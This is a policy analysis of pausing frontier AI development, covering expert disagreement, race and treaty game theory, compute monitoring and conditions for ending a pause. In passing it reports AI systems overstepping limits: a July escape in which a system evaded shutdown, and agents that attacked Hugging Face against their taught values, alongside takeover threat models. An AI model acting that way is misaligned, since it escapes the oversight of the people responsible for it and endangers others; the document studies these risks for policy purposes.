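Officials cannot choose which side to trust by comparing track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI has also advanced faster than many experts expected. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the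 best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Yet on a broader question about how much AI would matter by 2040, 74% of the panel had barely changed their forecasts in nine months.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in public statements. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, they used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They then compared optimists with pessimists, including pairs who had never met, to find where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, 40.1% of these points of divergence concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present facts, and only 11.1% values.

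LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects gradual improvement, with good AI systems available to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks there is no second chance after an existential failure.

Podcast guests are not a fair sample of researchers, and people often leave their values unspoken. But Koçak and colleagues tried to recover unspoken premises, and their result agrees with that of the adversarial collaboration, where people had weeks to make their values explicit. Their result is reasonably good evidence about why people disagree on the size of the risk. It may not explain why they disagree on when to halt, because two people could agree on every probability and still choose different dates if only one of them counts future generations.

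In principle, researchers can test claims about cause and effect, and forecasts eventually prove right or wrong. Koçak and colleagues see this as a reason for hope, though they warn that the dispute may turn into a conflict over identity and values. But the most important forecasts here are about whether people will lose control of AI, and waiting to see whether those come true would mean deciding too late.

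### How one developer can set the pace

Suppose five developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 20% chance of judging it safe to continue. The chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one continues is about 67%. For a 90% chance that all five stop, each would have to be about 98% likely to stop.

One holdout can also lead the others to resume work. If all five made a conditional promise like Anthropic's, the 67% would be the chance that none of them has to stop.

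Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied the general problem. Each of several parties can take a step that affects everyone, and each takes it if it seems good for the world. Their estimates contain random errors. If the step is actually harmful and each party has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* parties takes it is

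1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Nobody in the model is greedy or reckless, and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The harm arises because the party with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and the more parties there are, the further that party's estimate is likely to be above the true value. In one example, each party has about a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful step. With four parties, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%.

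Real developers also want money and prestige, which makes it more likely that one of them will continue. But their judgments are not independent, because they read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the chance that anyone continued would fall from 67% to 20%, but they would also make the same mistakes, and none of them would object.

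Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests. One way is for a developer that thinks it is safe to continue to imagine that the other four, with similar evidence, have all concluded the opposite. In that case, the developer is most likely wrong. Another way is for each party to follow the group's decision even when it disagrees. The table shows how much a majority vote would help if every party obeyed the result.

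| Chance that each party wrongly goes on | At least one of two goes on | At least one of five goes on | A majority of five votes to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 6% |
| 40% | 64% | 92% | 32% |

The second column shows one advantage of leaving the decision to governments. If the United States and China each decided for all their own developers, there would be two chances of a mistake instead of five. But a mistake by either government would let every developer in that country proceed at the same time.

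A vote helps only if most of the voters judge well, and that depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among the parties able to take a step leaves out those who could have become able to take it but thought it a bad idea. AI development has this problem because each worried researcher who resigns leaves the remaining staff a little less worried on average. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving to avoid contributing to a race with OpenAI. Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting everyone affected vote, which is close to Ord's demand for the support of at least half of humanity.

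One argument for acting alone is that lone dissenters have often done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. This argument is weaker when the step could be irreversible, as a loss of control might be.

When every party has to consent, the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the limits. If resuming development had become safe, but each country independently had a 20% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, there would be a 36% chance that at least one of them blocked it. If five countries held vetoes, the chance would be 67%. This adds to Barnett's worry that a halt might never end.

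If a joint halt also needs everyone's consent to begin, it is hard to start and to end. A group of five could instead let any two members start a short pause and require a majority to extend it. If each member had an 80% chance of recognising a real danger, two or more would recognise it 99% of the time. If each also had a 20% chance of a false alarm when there was no danger, the group would start a needless pause 26% of the time. That may be acceptable for a pause of a few weeks, but not for a halt that could last for years.

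### Agreement on the danger without agreement on the remedy

Coxon's resignation also shows that researchers who share a fear about AI can respond to it differently. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but added that Anthropic was trying its best.

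Researchers who agree on the size of the risk can still reasonably disagree about whether to stay at Anthropic. Someone who thinks a competitor would take Anthropic's place may do more good by staying to make its models safer, while someone who thinks Anthropic speeds up the race has reason to leave. These are judgments about how companies respond to one another, and knowing more about AI does not settle them.

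Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, went further in November. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. His earlier estimate in *The AI Risk Spectrum* was 46%. We can't tell whether he has become more worried, because "high" has no number and a takeover is not the only kind of catastrophe. But unlike a lifetime probability, a three-year deadline helps determine when to act. If he is right, a joint halt that takes four years to arrange may come too late. Someone who expects AGI around 2050, as the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did in the spring, could think four years is soon enough.

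Interviews from August and September 2025 show the same split over remedies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviewees were divided over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would bring a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. Some thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem. Almost all favoured more transparency. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those who accepted had probably thought more about the subject than most, so the 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about the whole field. The split over red lines is more informative because it appeared among people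 who mostly shared the concern.

Disagreement among researchers lets officials choose which experts to cite. Those who want to slow AI can cite Hinton, Christiano and the 2023 survey in which more than a third of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while those who don't can cite LeCun and the finding that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. Both can claim to follow the science. Officials who don't want a slowdown need only say that the experts disagree, without convincing anyone that the worried researchers are wrong.

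### Agreeing on a trigger without agreeing on the risk

A joint halt would probably never happen if it required researchers to agree on the size of the risk. Agreement would not be enough either, because parties in a prisoner's dilemma can fail to cooperate even when they all understand the problem, as Dasdan (2025) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. But people can also cooperate without sharing the same reasons. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites a proposal for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, a term the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined for cases in which people agree on what to do but not on why.

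Suppose the parties are considering a trigger that would start a joint pause if an AI system copied itself to outside computers and evaded attempts to shut it down, and the pause would cost a company $10 billion. A sceptical company that sees a 2% chance of this ever happening expects the trigger to cost it $200 million. A worried company that sees a 60% chance would gladly pay for the protection. The sceptic might sign if the worried company promises not to press for a halt today. The more confident the sceptic is that the pause will never be triggered, the less it expects signing to cost, so in this case disagreement makes a bargain easier.

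This bargain works only if the parties disagree about whether the event will happen, not if they both expect it and disagree about what it would mean. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides thought that AI would almost certainly surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100. A sceptic would therefore refuse a trigger based on that level of ability, since accepting it would mean a near-certain $10 billion loss to prevent a danger the sceptic doesn't believe in.

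The same project suggests a better kind of trigger. One of the best questions it found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations would. The worried side would be somewhat reassured if years passed without any. Even so, the organisers expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. A trigger can still work without consensus, as long as each party accepts the event as a sufficient reason to pause.

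When parties that disagree about the risks of AGI agree to pause once certain evidence appears, the more worried side has to accept a later trigger than it would like, because sceptics will want strong evidence, which tends to arrive late. The worried side should accept a late trigger only if preparations are far enough along for the pause to begin within days.

OpenAI's two-week pause gives the idea some support, because the company's rule on cyber capability helped cause the pause without staff having to agree on the odds of extinction. But OpenAI alone wrote the rule and judged when it applied. The July escape was close to the kind of demonstration sceptics had asked for, but it did not lead to a joint pause because the companies had never agreed that such an event should trigger one.

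People who disagree about the outcome, or work for competitors, can at least study the problem together. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Hinton, Bengio and others. Almost everyone Field and colleagues interviewed supported transparency. That support is useful because a trigger for stopping or slowing down is useless if outsiders cannot find out that a company has reached it.

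Some optimists have a particular reason to support triggers. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, some who thought an enormous catastrophe unlikely expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules in time. Their optimism depends on someone reacting to those warnings, so if they oppose every arrangement for reacting, they make their forecast less likely to come true.

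The bargain is weakest when it takes effect. The sceptical company expects to lose $200 million when it signs, but it faces the full $10 billion loss once an evaluator reports that a system has evaded shutdown. If it still doubts the danger, it has a strong incentive to argue that the test was flawed or that the system only half succeeded. The parties therefore have to decide beforehand who will judge whether the trigger has been met, and give that judge the access needed.

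## Whether a stop can hold among rivals

Even if everyone accepts the trigger for a pause, the pause can collapse if a rival gains by ignoring it. Competition limits how long a developer or country can sustain a pause, which also changes the best time to start one.

### Spending a lead

The simplest case has one leader and one follower. The leader stops making its AI more capable, works on safety, and resumes just before the follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to Gan's earlier model of the final phase and finds that a six-month lead can allow a pause longer than six months.

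The follower gains ground through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered. Let *a* be the capability it gains each month from its own research, *G* the gap between the two, and *δ* the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, and it catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) · ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. A follower six months behind that owed four fifths of its progress to copying would need about 12 months. One that did all its own research would need only six.

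Gan's main scenario has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan uses them to calculate how much the follower must be copying, which nobody has measured directly. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would have more computing power than the leader had when it made the same progress. Good security lets the leader pause for longer before the follower catches up, and halving the rate of copying extends the pause from 12 months to about 15.

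If both countries race in this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months at the start of the final phase and moves its research computing to safety work, the chance falls to 29%, though the leader has no lead left at the end. The pause helps this much only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the follower carries on through its own dangerous stages, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

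Competition also makes it more dangerous to slow down late. Without a rival, a monthly cap on risk lowers the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a racing follower, the same cap raises the overall chance from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most near the end and the follower catches up just when both have their most dangerous models. If the final phase lasts 18 months, the best time for the leader to pause is at the start. If it lasts 36 months, the best time to start the pause is about month 15, and the remaining risk is 49%.

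The leader could also slow down without stopping. The follower can't pass the leader by copying it, so the leader stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, keeping that pace takes less than 1% of the leader's computing power. But a very slow leader gives the follower time to build dangerous models of its own. The best steady slowdown Gan reports, with 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, leaves a 41% risk, which is higher than the risk with the 12-month pause.

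### A leader, a government or a treaty

Bostrom compares a pause by the leading developer with a government order and an international ban. They differ most in what ends them.

A lone leader's pause can continue after a competitor catches up. Bostrom thinks the competitor might agree to halt too, perhaps under some pressure from its government, if the case for more safety work is very strong by then. But each new developer that reaches the same level must also agree, so the pause eventually ends.

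A government order covers every developer in the country, so how long it can last depends on the country's lead over foreign rivals. Suppose the top American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. On its own, it could pause only briefly before the American competitor caught up, but an order that stopped both American companies could use the whole six-month lead. Bostrom thinks an order based on officials' practical judgment is less likely to last too long than one that follows a mass movement against AI. He thinks a rule allowing AGI once developers meet a safety standard might be better than a ban in theory, but he expects lawmakers to have trouble writing the standard precisely enough.

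An international ban can last as long as its members keep to it, because it doesn't depend on anyone's lead over their rivals. But if enforcement is weak, it would stop only the careful developers.

These forms are compatible. A government could negotiate a ban now while its leading developers save their lead in case the talks fail.

### A race that a bigger disaster does not slow

When two rival states are level, neither has a lead it could use to slow down without falling behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first posted in December 2025) models a race between two such states, each able to deploy an AGI.

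The state that deploys first is the leader. It pays a cost *I*, and the game ends. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and yields a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Suppose the AGI is 80% likely to be safe and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each state loses 200. The state that deploys first, the leader, loses 10 by deploying and gains 50 if the AGI is safe, while the follower gains nothing. The leader's expected payoff is then 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and the follower's is −40. Both would get 0 if neither deployed. But if each state expects the other to deploy, both will try to deploy first, because −10 is better than −40.

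Both states would do better to wait. If more research raised the chance of a safe AGI to 95%, the leader's expected payoff would be 27.5 and the follower's −10, an improvement of at least 30 for each. But neither can count on reaching 95%, because the other may deploy in the meantime.

A worse catastrophe does not help a stop hold. If each state would lose 400 in it, the leader expects −50 and the follower −80. Going first is still better by 30, because both payoffs include the same expected loss from the catastrophe.

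When the follower gets nothing, a state has a reason to go first if the prize is worth more than *I*/*π*, which is 12.5 in the example. Deployment is better than having no AGI only if the prize exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*, which is 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". It exists whenever a catastrophe is possible, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. If *D* is 400, it runs from 12.5 to 112.5.

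Under nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy fears retaliation, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason both sides have to wait. In Tan's race, a state that waits has no such protection against its rival's AGI.

The result gets worse if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. The advantage of going first then rises from 30 to 50, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. A warning about the danger could therefore speed up a race between two states that distrust each other's safety work.

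Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a large deposit that a state or company loses if it deploys an AGI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice what each state would lose in the catastrophe to remove the suicide region entirely, which is 400 in the example, or eight times the prize. Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay this when the catastrophe is global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help. Another difficulty is that the players are states, and a state may refuse to hand over its deposit.

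The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 44% of it would remove the suicide region. The share needed rises with the size of the catastrophe but never exceeds half, because at half nobody gains by being first. This seems more practical than the deposit, although the follower would have to trust the winner to hand over the share after becoming far more powerful.

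Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a state can only choose between going first and going second, and has no way to make both itself and its rival wait. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts earlier, when the states are still deciding whether to race. In that study, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of going first, so the size of the catastrophe does matter. Together, the two models give a good reason to negotiate before either side believes the other is about to deploy.

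Monitoring also works better early. A state that can verify that its rival is years from AGI can take its time over safety, but one that learns its rival is weeks away may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

### Whether racing pays

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject Tan's premise that a rival will race whatever one does. They start with the usual case for racing and change its payoffs step by step. The table shows one country's payoffs in each version.

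| Assumption added at each step | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, so a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the third row, holding back is as good as racing only if the rival is certain to hold back. In the last row, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one third. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Mutual restraint is stable in this game, but so is a race between countries that don't trust each other.

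Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as rankings, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the final change, which makes restraint by both sides clearly better than racing alone. They argue that cooperation would lower the shared risks and the chance of war, and would allow joint work on safety. These reasons are plausible, but a government that mainly fears domination by its rival could reasonably rank the outcomes differently.

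Their doubts about domination are more persuasive. The winner might need a very large lead to overpower a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival could reduce that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. An AI that improves itself fast enough to create such a lead is also more likely to escape its owner's control. If these doubts are correct, the follower's share in Tan's model is above zero even without a treaty, and the suicide region is narrower.

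They also argue that one country's racing can cause its rival to race. In July 2025 they saw no real race to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers released their models openly. That evidence is now more than a year old, and US officials have since said publicly that they want to beat China. But the argument still applies to China's next decision, because seeing the US speed up gives China more reason to do the same.

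States could try to enforce a halt without an agreement by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutually assured AI malfunction". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might gain time. But as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models without the large data centres that make good targets. If projects also become hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile strike, which would risk nuclear escalation.

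### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

A pause by both countries can last longer than the leader's advantage. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, little better than the 29% if only one country pauses for that long. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 6.7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%. These figures also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

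But the longer the pause lasts, the more tempting cheating becomes. The countries stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. A secret programme started a year into the pause would therefore do research twice as fast as one started at the beginning, and one started after two years would do it four times as fast, while the level of AI it was trying to reach would be the same.

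The table shows how this changes a pause that begins with the follower six months behind. The payoff from cooperating is net of monitoring costs, and each country would get 1.00 from racing.

| Months into the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Slowest average time to detection that deters cheating | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
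| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

By the same equations, the catch-up time would be about three and a half months after 36 months.

The detection times follow from the payoffs Gan gives each country. Before monitoring costs, cooperation is worth 2.5 and successful cheating 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0. A 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% requires faster and more expensive inspections. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement, and both would rather race.

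A 32% chance of detection removes the profit from cheating, but 68% of attempts would still succeed. Few governments would accept that risk when their survival might be at stake. By Gan's formula, reducing the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times as much as either country would pay for.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold for nearly all of a 36-month pause. If it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. A two-month delay in restarting would lower the limit to month 10.9. A commitment by both countries to do the same amount of safety research, verified by inspectors, would raise it to month 25.5.

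The game also treats a country as having lost once its rival passes the frozen frontier. Yet in the same scenario, a follower that cheated for the whole 36 months would still finish the final phase after the leader, because the leader's own research is much faster. The agreement is easier to keep if only finishing first matters, and harder if the payoffs reflect the scenario's very high risk of catastrophe. In that case, a race would be so deadly at first that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and the follower would know it. Safety research makes the leader's threat to restart believable after 6.1 months, but monitoring becomes too expensive at 10.4 months.

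The general result is more reliable than any of these dates. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, each side has less and less time to respond to cheating, even though neither side's AI appears to change.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, includes a much longer pause. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and researchers work openly.

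Gan's main scenario fits this plan only loosely. It freezes AI at the beginning of the final phase, while Plan A would pause at the end. After six years of cooperation, the two countries might also be closer than six months apart. For countries with equal capability and computing power, Gan asks how long a secret programme would need to gain a decisive lead. If that means the progress of the first 12 months of the final phase at full speed, the time needed after *d* months of pause is

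12 · log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months.

This is 12 months at the start, 3.9 months after two years and about 16 days after five years. Sixteen days would hardly be enough for inspectors to find a secret programme and for the other side to respond.

Computing power would have to grow about a thousandfold during the pause for the window to shrink that far. Governments that can count chips could also limit how many factories make. If total computing power stopped growing when the pause began, the window would no longer shrink for this reason, although better algorithms could still shrink it. A cap on chips would also reduce the overhang when development resumed, but it would leave less computing power for ordinary uses of existing AI, such as medicine and business.

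Under Gan's assumptions, a five-year pause on training alone would probably break down, while one that also covers chip production has a much better chance of holding. Gan's results also favour short pauses that the parties renew. Each renewal would let them tighten inspections before the old standard becomes too slow.

### What inspectors would have to find

Inspectors have to find cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose a treaty requires them to find it within a year, which is just fast enough at the start of Gan's main scenario. If the follower begins to cheat at month 12, it catches up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who discover the cheating after ten months meet the treaty's deadline but are too late. Gan recommends a detection deadline that gets shorter over time, or an earlier end to the pause.

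The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. According to Gan, a 1989 US assessment of START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear arms, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. AI makes each of these harder. Inspectors may see a busy data centre without knowing what it is computing, and if they find a forbidden model, they may not know how much advantage it gives the violator.

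Anthropic's claim that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos is only partly right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that frontier AI may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. A country would struggle to hide a large data centre and its electricity supply, but it could hide a forbidden training run inside one that it had declared for serving customers. A missile silo is harder to disguise this way because it has no comparable civilian use.

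A secret programme might also be small. In Gan's main scenario, the follower makes most of its progress by copying, so its own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. Inspectors who accounted for 98% of the world's chips could still miss such a programme. They would need to look for stolen models and research results as well as undeclared chips.

Inspections can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with cheating. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns how a data centre trains its models could take that knowledge home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore call for methods that confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible.

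Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, collect proposals for controlling the chips themselves. Some would follow chips from the factory to the user:

- a global register of computing power, with a record of each chip's owners
- identity checks on buyers, and checks on where the chips are after the sale
- monitoring of the materials and equipment needed to make advanced chips.

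Other proposals would build the limits into the hardware. A chip could stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, be unable to exceed a set amount of computation, or connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips. Governments would support both approaches with export controls and limits on production.

A register of chips would help reveal missing ones, but it wouldn't show what the registered chips were doing. Limits built into the hardware could stop a forbidden run inside a declared data centre if the owner couldn't remove them. An effective system probably needs both, along with human inspectors.

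Better algorithms weaken any limit on computation, so Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. The panel would test models on a broad set of capabilities and lower the limit whenever a model reached the same level of capability with less computation. This is more practical than predicting the effect of each new algorithm, but the panel would learn about a more efficient method only after somebody had used it openly.

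### How early the work has to start

Estimates of how long these systems would take to build are largely guesswork, because rival powers have never run one for AI. Still, some parts would clearly take longer than others.

Inspections of large, known data centres could begin soonest. MIRI's draft treaty sets a target of opening large clusters to inspection within 120 days, but that period starts only after governments have agreed on the rules and trained inspectors.

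A register of new chips could start with the records of the few companies that make them, but tracing chips already sold would take longer. Some owners have resold or moved theirs, and a country that planned to cheat would have good reason to under-report. Governments will have more chips to trace the longer they wait.

Controls inside the hardware would probably take longest. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these are not ready for use. Engineers have to design them, and outside experts have to try to break them, before factories can put them into new chips. Existing chips would still lack the controls. If every new chip had them and total computing power doubled every six months, controlled chips would provide three quarters of the total after a year. But the old chips would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the controls were introduced,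 which could be more than enough for a secret programme.

Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, which may be enough time for all of this. If the pause had to start within a year or two, governments would rely mainly on inspections of known data centres and incomplete chip records. They could still hold a joint pause of a few months, since Gan's catch-up times are longest at the start. A pause of several years would need chip tracking and hardware controls, so governments that want that option in 2028 would have to start funding the engineering now.

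## What would show readiness for the final phase

Even if a joint pause holds, it must end at some point, and ending it requires evidence that going on is safe enough. A developer that never pauses needs the same kind of evidence to decide whether to enter the final phase.

### What there is to show

Some of the evidence concerns whether the AI system is aligned and whether people can monitor it well enough to notice if it is not. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to do the task people set it, from value alignment, where it keeps to its principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Everyday use gives plenty of evidence about goal alignment, because customers notice when a model ignores them. Value alignment is much harder to observe, because it matters most in situations that developers did not foresee. Pachocki says the agents that attacked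 Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

Other evidence concerns the protection around the system, such as security against theft, containment during tests and defences in the outside world. Good protection can make it acceptable to study a model whose alignment is in doubt. Even a well-aligned model needs good security, because someone who steals it can retrain it.

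Society has to be ready too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has found so many software flaws that patching them is now the bottleneck in cyber defence. A readiness criterion could therefore set a maximum time for power companies and hospitals to fix a serious flaw. Governments might also need working plans for mass unemployment.

Whoever decides whether to start the final phase also needs the right to do so. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would be aligned in a narrow sense but could still help that owner seize power. Testing the AI would not reveal this danger, because it comes from the owner. Ord puts the burden of proof on developers and also wants evidence that most people accept the risk.

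These criteria don't all have to apply at once. A developer that wants to study a new model in isolation mainly has to show good protection. Before it lets the model run its AI research, it also needs strong evidence of alignment and monitoring. Deploying a superintelligence would require all of the evidence, including public consent.

### Ending an international agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, Finke (2026) asks when countries should relax a joint limit on AI. Earlier proposals concentrated on the limits themselves. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement with a cap on training computation like the one in the MIRI treaty. In this scenario, some countries outside the agreement might still be able to build frontier AI, and no member can switch off another's data centres. Members would raise the cap in steps.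 Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition and a condition for ending the agreement a termination condition.

Finke looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements and found that none contains a test for deciding that the agreement has achieved its purpose and can end. Most have time limits or rules for early withdrawal. Four of the eight concern nuclear arms: START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The others are the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol.

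START had a 15-year term, and either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had a minimum term of about 14 years and ended after Japan gave notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. Countries can also stay in an agreement and neglect it. By September 2025, seven months after the deadline, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted their emissions plans.

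The ozone agreements are the most useful precedent for AI. In the Vienna Convention, governments that did not know enough to commit to specific cuts agreed to research the problem first. Finke would copy this approach but impose restrictions immediately, because AI is advancing much faster than ozone loss did. The members would work out the exit conditions while the restrictions were in force.

According to Finke, a good relaxation condition is accurate, meaning that countries meet it only if the risk has fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy its wording and opponents of AI may try to block it. It is also verifiable, so members can agree on whether they have met it. It preserves sovereignty, because a country with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. Finally, it has a successful precedent.

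Where these qualities conflict, Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Fear makes them more willing to accept inspections, while the expected gains make an unnecessary halt expensive. But verifiability should probably rank higher. If the United States believed that a condition was satisfied and China did not, the condition's accuracy would do little to help end the pause peacefully.

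The table gives Finke's grades for seven candidates.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all members must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a member leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
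| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, gets a high grade for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and members could relax the limit once the agreement made little difference to that risk. Governments might not accept the council's estimate, because they may want to be more cautious or worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI. Experts' estimates also differ so much that the choice of council members could decide the result.

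Alternatively, the council could judge solutions to narrower problems, much as mathematicians do for a list of prize problems. Researchers might have to build a useful AI with a mathematical proof that it meets certain safety requirements, or explain a capable model's outputs using a complete list of its concepts. Such conditions are easier to check, but a system could satisfy one and still be dangerous in another way. Finke does not consider any of them sufficient alone.

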